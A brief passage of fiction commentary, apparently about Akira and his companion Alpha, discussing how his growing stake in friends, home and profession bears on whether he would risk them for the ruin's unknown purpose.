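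The missing facts about the ruin matter more as Akira's life improves. He has almost nothing to lose when he meets Alpha, but he later gains friends, a home and a profession, and he might reasonably decide that he no longer wants to risk them for a purpose he doesn't know. He likes to tell Alpha that "resolve is my responsibility", because she can help him with everything except the will to go through with a fight. He would need to hear about the others before he could properly resolve to take on the ruin.
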